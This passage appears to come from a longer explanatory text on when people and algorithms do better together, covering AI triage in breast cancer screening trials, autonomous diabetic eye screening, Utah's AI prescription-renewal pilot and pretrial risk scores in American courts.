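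Other papers from 2026 examine how much a person's mistakes and an AI's must differ for advice to help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that informative advice can make decisions worse if people misjudge how far it overlaps with their own evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* extends this by mapping tasks according to the AI's capability and its overlap with the worker's evidence. Depending on where a task falls on this map, and on how much the worker trusts the AI and allows for the overlap, the worker and AI together do best, the advice does harm, or the AI should decide alone.

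*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers an expert who reasons perfectly but does not know how good the AI is, as happens when a new model is introduced. The paper treats the expert's and the AI's estimates as signals of the truth with some error added. If the two errors are unrelated, or if the AI tends to err high when the expert errs low, the expert can always gain by giving a little weight to the information in the AI's estimate that the expert does not already have. The expert only needs to be sure that the AI's estimates have some minimum connection to the truth.

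If both tend to err in the same direction, the expert can be certain of gaining only when

γ < δ · v

Here γ is the largest covariance the expert thinks possible between their own error and the AI's, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the expert's own estimates that is error. For a very accurate expert v is close to zero, so even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes as the AI removes the guarantee. The guarantee can survive more shared error when the expert is poor, but Byun and Wilder point out that such an expert relies on the AI because their own estimates are weak, which brings the arrangement closer to automation.

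They then compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting questions and social science experiments, and found that people and models tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably eliminate it. They suggest that developers train and test models for how much they add to a person's judgment, not just how often they are right. Their guarantee covers improvement over the expert alone, and outperforming the AI as well would be even harder.

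### Whether complementarity is the right test

Most of the arrangements in these studies do not achieve complementarity, but some researchers think that test is too narrow. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, advice should be judged by whether experts do better with it than without it. Most of the advice they reviewed met that standard.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* raises broader objections. The test for complementarity only compares the pair with the físician and the program working alone. A physician who is right 55% of the time and a program that is right 56% of the time therefore pass if they reach 58% together, while a pair that reaches 94% fails if the program alone reaches 95%. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group of patients. The test also ignores what the gain requires,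 such as the two extra minutes per case in the trial on treatment decisions, which would matter a great deal in a crowded clinic.

Another objection is that complementarity can be observed only after the correct answers are known, so a physician cannot use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient. The paper proposes treating a history of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. Other evidence would include whether performance holds up when the software changes and whether the people using it are competent to use it.

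These are good reasons not to judge an expert's contribution by average accuracy alone, but they don't justify an arrangement that does worse than the algorithm on the outcome that matters. If physicians are valuable because they catch rare, disastrous errors, a loss function that weights those errors heavily will reflect that, and the physician and algorithm together may then pass the test. No such measure will capture accountability or patients' trust. A hospital that keeps physicians in charge for those reasons should still find out how many correct diagnoses it gives up by doing so.

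## Sorting medical images to reduce radiologists' workload

Breast screening programmes have tried several ways of dividing work between software and radiologists. In a Swedish trial, the Transpara software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. In a Spanish trial, it cleared nearly two-thirds of mammograms by itself, and in an American clinic, radiologists who each read alone used it for advice. The results differed enough that a hospital can't predict its own from the software's accuracy.

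### Standard double reading

In most European programmes, as in the German unit, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and discuss suspicious cases at a consensus meeting. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives figures for Norway in 2024. For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists did 2,000 readings, discussed about 72 cases at a meeting, recalled 32 women for further tests and found cancer in 6.

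Double reading still misses many cancers. Lehnen and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Many of the missed cancers appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

Software can raise the number of cancers found at screening by detecting more that would never have caused harm, which leads to needless treatment. This is a particular worry with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Interval cancers are therefore important for judging software, because fewer women should develop them if it finds more of the dangerous cancers.

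### One radiologist or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), one radiologist read each mammogram in the AI-supported group that had an exam score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the software's marks on the image. They recalled women in the riskiest 1% unless the software had made an obvious mistake.

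If a tenth of women score 10, this rule requires about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200. The actual reduction was 44%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard, but the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

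Sensitivity did rise, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published rates therefore imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, which fits the 29% increase in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. (That headline is wrong about interval cancers.)

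Screening with AI thus found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Some might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many were of each kind. Encouragingly, the AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, although Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

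A radiologist still looked at every image in MASAI, so the trial cannot show whether images with low scores need a human reader at all. It also cannot separate the effects of the sorting and the marks. Several Swedish and Danish programmes have adopted AI anyway, largely because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

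### Tagging normal images and warning of possible misses

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram, but software from the German company Vara changed what they saw. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites that used the software.

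The software contains two kinds of model. One, which its developers tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, tags the least suspicious images, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The other, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these images without help, and a warning appears only if the radiologist judges the image unsuspicious. The warning marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. For all other images the software shows no assessment, which avoids the harm that uncertain estimates caused in the chest X-ray experiment.

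In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw a warning 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings, and only follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. DCIS made up about 0.6 per 1,000 of the increase in cancers found, and the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

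The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each image whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged images with the AI software and then switched to their usual software, partly because it had a better zoom tool. The AI group therefore contained too many easy images. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read each image, and several other methods gave similar results. The result is still less certain than one from a randomised comparison.

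The "normal" tags may also have made radiologists less careful, so that they missed cancers they would otherwise have seen. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged images, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. But some radiologists may instead have moved doubtful images to their usual software, and with so few cancers, the difference might be due to chance.

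Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% fewer readings. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as well if those were the only ones they saw.

### Leaving low-risk images unread

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested AI triage of breast images. Each of 31,301 women had her images assessed in two ways. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read them without AI. Under the AI strategy, the Transpara software classed exams with scores of 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every woman's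 images received the standard readings, so no woman depended on the software alone.

The AI strategy needed 22,768 readings instead of 62,602, a reduction of 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under the standard strategy. But the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance and meant about 220 more recalls. The extra recalls came from the images that radiologists read with the software's help, since nobody is recalled from an unread image.

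Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers. Both strategies detected 174 of them, the AI strategy alone detected 54, and the standard strategy alone detected 24. Eleven of those 24 were in images that the software had classed as low-risk, and the other 13 were in images that radiologists using the AI strategy had read and passed.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 cancers in unread images with the 54 that standard reading missed. This comparison favors the company's product because it omits 13 other cancers that the AI strategy missed. The AI strategy missed 24 in total, which is still clearly fewer than 54. ScreenPoint Medical also reports that in 91% of the 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers noticed the cancer, so a single radiologist might well have missed it too.

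Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, which build up a partly three-dimensional image of the breast. The software cleared about 9,150 of these exams and 10,760 ordinary mammograms, so it missed about 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and 0.2 per 1,000 cleared mammograms. The software may be worse at tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see more cancers in these images and therefore find more of the ones the software missed. Either way, a clinic that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on the average for both types of exam.

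The trial could not compare interval cancers because women received treatment if either strategy found their cancer. ScreenPoint Medical says that neither American nor European regulators have cleared Transpara for use without a radiologist.

### Arbitration, recalls and the time saved

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies covering about a million screening exams and found that replacing one of the two radiologists with software can shift work to arbitration rather than simply halve it. Somebody has to arbitrate when the software and the remaining radiologist disagree. The number of cases needing arbitration rose by 270% in one study of 275,900 mammograms and by 305% in an Australian study, although a stricter threshold for the software reduced the Australian increase to 113%.

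Triage did better. Recalls fell by 11% on average, the number of cancers found did not change significantly, and most studies had 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. However, 11 of the 13 studies were not prospective, and many simulated the new arrangement on old images. The large increases in arbitration come from these simulations. In the one prospective study that replaced a reader, arbitration fell by 21%.

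Hovda and colleagues assume that a reading takes one minute, a consensus discussion among two or three radiologists five minutes, and a recall an hour. On these figures, Norway's radiologists spend only 9% of their time reading screening images, and replacing one of the two readers with software would save 4.5% of their time. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra recalls would take more time than the software saved.

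The same figures give a rough estimate of the time saved in Córdoba. The AI strategy cut readings by 64%, which avoided 39,834 readings, or about 660 hours of work. Its additional recalls would take about 220 hours, a third of the time saved, not counting the time spent on consensus. The images left unread are also the ones that radiologists read fastest. In PRAIM, images tagged "normal" took 39 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds for the others.

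American clinics normally have one radiologist read each mammogram, so there is no second reading for software to replace. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that radiologists in a study led from Johns Hopkins Medicine found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women when they used Transpara as an adviser, compared with 6.7 in the two years before they had it. The recall rate was 12.8% with the software and 12.3% before. Neither change was statistically significant. But the study included only about 46,000 women in total, too few to rule out the gain of one cancer per 1,000 that PRAIM and AITIC found.

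| Study | Role of the software | Readings | Cancers found at screening | Recall rate with and without the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Chooses one reader or two, and marks suspicious areas | −44% | +29% | 2.2% and 2.0% (interim result) |
| PRAIM, Germany | Tags normal images and warns of possible misses | No change | +18% | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| AITIC, Spain | Clears low-risk images alone and advises on the rest | −64% | +15% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
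| Johns Hopkins, United States | Advises a single reader | No change | +4%, not significant | 12.8% and 12.3% |

The American results suggest that the software might be more useful there for clearing images than for advising radiologists. It classed 61.3% of exams, about 15,000, as low-risk. Radiologists recalled 8.5% of the women in this group, nearly 1,300, and found eight cancers. Leaving these images unread would have spared those women a recall but missed the cancers. It would also have removed the only human reader, which none of the European trials did in women's actual care.

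### Choosing a threshold for unread images

To decide which images to leave unread, a clinic needs to know how many cancers it would miss. The simplest measure is the number of cancers among the images that would go unread, divided by the number of those images. In AITIC this is 11 out of 19,917, or 0.55 per 1,000, and in the American study it is about 0.53 per 1,000. But these figures include only cancers that radiologists found, and researchers would have to follow the women afterwards to count the ones that everybody missed.

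In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied 114,229 old mammograms from one American institution. Doctors had diagnosed cancer within a year of 864 of them. An open-source model called Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that scored at or below a given cut-off.

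Let U be the number of unread images, C the number of cancers among them, and R the number of those cancers that radiologists had in fact found. Then

gross missed cancers per 1,000 unread images = 1,000 × C / U

net missed cancers per 1,000 unread images = 1,000 × R / U

At a cut-off of 0.20, three-quarters of the images go unread. They contain 223 cancers, of which radiologists had found 141. The gross figure, which counts all 223, is 2.6 per 1,000. The net figure is 1.7 per 1,000 because it leaves out the cancers that radiologists also missed.

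Radiologists might also read the remaining images better, because they would have fewer of them and more would show cancer. Let M be the number of cancers in the remaining images that radiologists originally missed, and p the share of these that they would now find. The adjusted figure is

1,000 × (R − pM) / U

At the 0.20 cut-off, M is 66. If p is 30%, radiologists find 20 of these cancers, and the net loss falls from 141 to 121.

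Nobody knows the true value of p, and Bernstein and colleagues present 30% only as an illustration. A more useful figure is the smallest p at which the clinic would miss no more cancers than before. This is R/M, which the last column of the table gives for four cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Share of images unread | Cancers per 1,000 unread images | Cancers lost that radiologists had found (R) | Cancers radiologists missed in the remaining images (M) | Share of M they must find to break even |
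|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.3 | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 1.2 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 1.9 | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 2.6 | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

At the 0.20 cut-off, the clinic would miss at least 75 more cancers than before, even if its radiologists read every remaining image perfectly. At 0.05, they would need to find just under a quarter of the cancers they used to miss for the clinic to miss no more than before. That may be realistic, but they could also miss more cancers in the images they still read, since the people who sorted galaxies did no better with an uneven mix.

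The average rate of missed cancers across all unread images also makes a high cut-off look safer than it is. A cut-off of 0.05 leaves 41,127 images unread and misses 30 cancers that radiologists had found, or 0.7 per 1,000 unread images. Raising it to 0.20 leaves another 44,093 images unread and misses another 111 cancers, or 2.5 per 1,000 additional unread images. The allocation rule implies that a clinic should raise the cut-off only until the expected harm from leaving the next image unread equals the cost of reading it.

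Reading an image takes a radiologist's time and can also lead to a false alarm. At the 0.05 cut-off, 2,444 healthy women would have avoided a recall, compared with 5,803 at the 0.20 cut-off.

Choosing a cut-off by statistical formula can hide a value judgment. The 0.20 cut-off maximises Youden's J, a common measure equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In this population, missing one cancer lowers J by the same amount as sending about 131 cancer-free images to a radiologist. If each reading takes a minute, a clinic that adopted this cut-off would treat one missed cancer as no worse than about two hours of reading.

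A score threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On old mammograms from five screening services, the software was more sensitive than the first human reader. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. A clinic therefore needs to test the threshold on its own images before leaving any unread. Radiologists should then keep reading a random sample of the low-risk images, because otherwise the clinic will learn of cancers the software missed only when women develop symptoms or return for screening.

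### Diabetic eye screening without a physician

Software already makes some medical decisions alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, the eye disease in the earlier example of retinal photographs. It was the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

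Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both of a patient's retinas, and the software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those without it.

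The software thus missed about one in eight of the patients it was supposed to find. That may be tolerable because the disease usually develops slowly, patients return every year, and a specialist examines everyone the software refers. More importantly, many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined at all. In a 2024 trial of 164 young people, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered some of them an automated exam at their diabetes clinic and referred the others to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group had an eye exam within six months, but only 22% of the second group did.

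Comparing the software with a specialist would miss this benefit, because many patients currently receive no exam. In the allocation rule, the expert's expected loss should therefore reflect the care that patients actually receive.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying automation in prescription renewals, where an error could do harm much sooner. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the first state-approved American programme in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. The law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive rules for companies testing AI.

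ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how the company Doctronic uses an automated system to renew prescriptions. A patient confirms their identity on the company's website and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

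The system can renew only drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for up to 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that the system covers 191 common drugs, and that independent pharmacists and the state reviewed the list. Human review is due to shrink in stages, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they do. The system then works alone and refers a request to a clinician only when its rules require it.

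These numbers are small for detecting rare harms. If physicians checked 250 renewals and found no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,250 renewals with no serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or roughly one in 400.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to halt the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wrote that each renewal needs a new clinical assessment because medicines can have side effects and interact with one another. The programme's own oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors.

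The state refused. According to Hooper Lundy, it found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" and pointed out that physicians were overseeing the current phase. This is a reasonable defence of the pilot while physicians check every renewal before it goes out, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether they can safely stop checking. The board's argument is also incomplete, because its strength depends on how carefully physicians assess patients during ordinary renewals. A fair test would give the same requests to the system and to physicians working as usual, and have independent experts judge both sets of decisions.

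Doctronic says its system agrees with physicians 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. The agreement rate does not show who was right in the other 3% of cases or how serious the mistakes were. It is unclear whether the FDA, which regulates medical software, must approve the system. The company's executives would not tell ABC News whether they had asked the agency.

The experiment has grown despite the objections. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) lists pilots by three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

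Doctronic has moved slowly. In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every order, although the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. From January to September it received 2,317 requests, and Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the review stages, no group of medicines could have reached, by the end of September, the 1,250 renewals required before the system can work alone.

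## Using risk scores to inform judges

American courts give software less authority than Utah gives Doctronic. A judge may see a defendant's risk score but still makes every decision. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, including one over an alleged assault on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted him to pay $300 before he went free, and his lawyer asked for a second chance. The commissioner, the judicial officer who runs such first hearings, thought it was a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." A signature bond is a written promise to return to court, with no money to pay.

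### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that predicts whether an arrested person awaiting trial, if released, will miss court, be arrested again before the case ends, or face a new arrest for a violent crime. Its developers used about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 American jurisdictions and checked the result on another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021).

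The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts, which do not include race or gender. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* (2020) lists which facts count towards each prediction.

| Fact about the person | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at the current arrest | | Yes | |
| Current offence is violent (counts more at age 20 or under) | | | Yes |
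| Another charge already pending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier felony conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court longer ago | Yes | | |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | | Yes | |

Each score is based on a sum of points. For missing court, a pending charge, any earlier conviction and a missed date more than two years ago each add one point. One missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. Software converts the total, which runs from 0 to 7, to a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. A person with a pending charge, no convictions and one recent missed date has three points, which is a 4 on the scale. New arrests have a similar scale, but violent arrests have only a flag, which is either present or absent.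 Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to calculate the scores by hand or to combine the three into one.

To turn a score such as 4 into a recommendation for a judge, each jurisdiction draws up a grid that matches the two scaled scores to a presumptive level of release, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains. In Dane County, this step also took account of state law and the county's resources, and produced a recommendation on bail and supervision. Two counties could give opposite recommendations for people with identical scores, because each grid reflects a local judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

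The PSA is still current in 2026, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* presents it as a tool for informing decisions, not making them. Dane County's commissioners may use the scores but don't have to follow them, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. Other courts use other tools. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found that every state used algorithms somewhere in its criminal justice system.

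### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County tested the PSA much as researchers test a drug. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated it for every case but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and often heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record.

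*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The printout made almost no difference overall. Commissioners ordered signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without it and 74.4% with it. The printout may have made them more lenient towards women (79% without and 84% with) and a little stricter with men (74% and 72%), but Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The printout had little effect on racial differences.

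Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same cases to compare the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the PSA, and the PSA's recommendation alone. Selective labels make this difficult, because nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment avoids the problem when comparing commissioners with and without the PSA printout, because both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would get into trouble on a signature bond. If a smaller share of the printout group received a signature bond and then got into trouble, the commissioners must have given cash bail to more of those who would have done so. The researchers can therefore measure the change in errors without knowing the total.

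Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the accuracy of commissioners' decisions, although they agreed with it in 75.5% of cases when they had seen it and 69.9% when they hadn't.

No court let the PSA decide alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for that comparison. In the group without printouts, the commissioner gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. The outcomes of the 195 are on record. Only about 5% of all defendants were charged with a new violent crime, so if the aim is to prevent violence, cash bail would have been unnecessary for the great majority of the 195. Even if the commissioner was wrong about all 89 of the others, the PSA would have made more errors than the commissioner.

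This is less damaging to the score than it sounds. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of these cases, while the commissioners imposed it in 25%. When an outcome is rare, a stricter rule nearly always makes more errors by this count, and a court that never imposed cash bail would be wrong only about 5% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that the county's grid was stricter than its commissioners, but not that the commissioners were better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. For missed court dates, the commissioners did clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. Below that, the data don't show which did better, although the PSA did not do clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

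Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's facts to Llama 3, an open language model far weaker than today's best models. Llama 3 was also stricter than the commissioners.

The full trial found a clearer change in decisions but no benefit from it. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people who scored 5 for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. The share of defendants involved in new criminal activity was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it. The trial also found no significant differences in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

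Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA was poor at sorting people by risk in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail itself had very little effect on people's behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with a small cash bail, for example, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either.

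If the second explanation is right, a more accurate score would not have helped much. The PSA is meant to identify people who are likely to miss court, who are not necessarily the people whom bail would bring back. Someone who will miss court whatever the commissioner orders is high risk, but cash bail won't change that unless the person can't pay and stays in jail.

The trial may also have understated the PSA's influence, since the same commissioners handled cases with and without a PSA printout. After reading hundreds of printouts, they may have started to weigh the same facts in cases that came without one.

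### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky tried a stronger measure in June 2011, when state law began requiring judges to consider a risk level (low, moderate or high) from a tool older than the PSA. The law also recommended no money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the change in a 2018 article, using more than a million cases. According to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), pretrial release rose by 4 percentage points but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation.

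Even that effect had shrunk by more than half by the start of 2016, Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose, and the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson allowed for trends that varied across the state.

Albright used the same law to test whether a recommendation affects judges separately from the prediction behind it. Most Kentucky judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011. The law added an official recommendation for how to act on them. If judges use algorithms only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

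But decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for people at low or moderate risk, compared with people at high risk, for whom there was no new recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had previously ignored the risk levels in about 20% of decisions, which explains some of the rise. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low-risk without an algorithm.

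Albright's explanation is that judges have less to lose from a mistake when there is a recommendation, because whoever designed it takes some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this account, though they don't measure blame directly. Designers should expect a recommended decision to influence judges more than a score does, even if it contains no more information.

Albright's large effect is compatible with Stevenson's small one because bail without money doesn't always lead to an additional release. Some defendants would have paid their bail and gone free anyway. The Intercept reports a 2019 study which found that, among moderate-risk defendants, Kentucky judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often when the defendant was Black.

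Results were better in Travis County, Texas. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares people whose cases fell just before and just after the county introduced a score. Detention before trial fell by 7% to 10%, mostly among people with low incomes. The study ruled out a meaningful rise in violent reoffending but found weaker evidence of a rise in non-violent reoffending. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes from the literature as a whole that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

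### Sentencing in Virginia

Risk scores are harder to use well in sentencing, because a sentence is partly a punishment for what the person has already done. Virginia has used a score statewide since 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, theft and fraud. Its designers set it to recommend alternatives to prison for about the lowest-risk quarter of those who would otherwise go there. Other states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing include Alabama, Idaho and Oregon, according to the *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023).

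Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's judges responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But public safety did not detectably improve, and incarceration did not fall.

Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. Judges therefore systematically departed from the recommendations. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac point out that earlier studies may have mistaken aims such as leniency toward the young for bad prediction. This objection could also be raised against the New York bail study.

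### Which judges override well

Angelova and colleagues found a way to separate a judge's leniency from the judge's skill. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. A fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides recommendations only because they prefer to release more or fewer people will match the algorithm at that release rate, while one who overrides because of mistaken predictions will do worse. For people whom the algorithm would release but the judge detained, the researchers estimated the missing outcomes from the records of more lenient judges.

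In the large mid-Atlantic city the study covers, judges' overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately, and for defendants of different races and ages.

The best tenth of the judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to come from how they used facts outside the algorithm's data. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also seem, from their decisions, to have given too much weight to an out-of-state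 address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, which did not reduce misconduct.

These judges mostly did worse than their algorithm, whereas Dane County's commissioners seemed to do better than theirs. The methods explain some of this difference. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so an algorithm could not score worse just for being strict, while Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA at the cut-offs Dane County had chosen. The PSA also ranked people poorly in Dane County. To decide whether its judges should follow its score, a court has to check how well the score ranks its own defendants, and then examine the cut-offs separately.

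Replacing the judges in the mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm would reduce misconduct at the present release rate, but it would also lose the contribution of the best judges. These judges are hard to identify by their credentials because they resemble the others in experience and politics. The one notable difference is that fewer had worked in law enforcement.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure did not make these judges more skilful.

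### The fairness conflict

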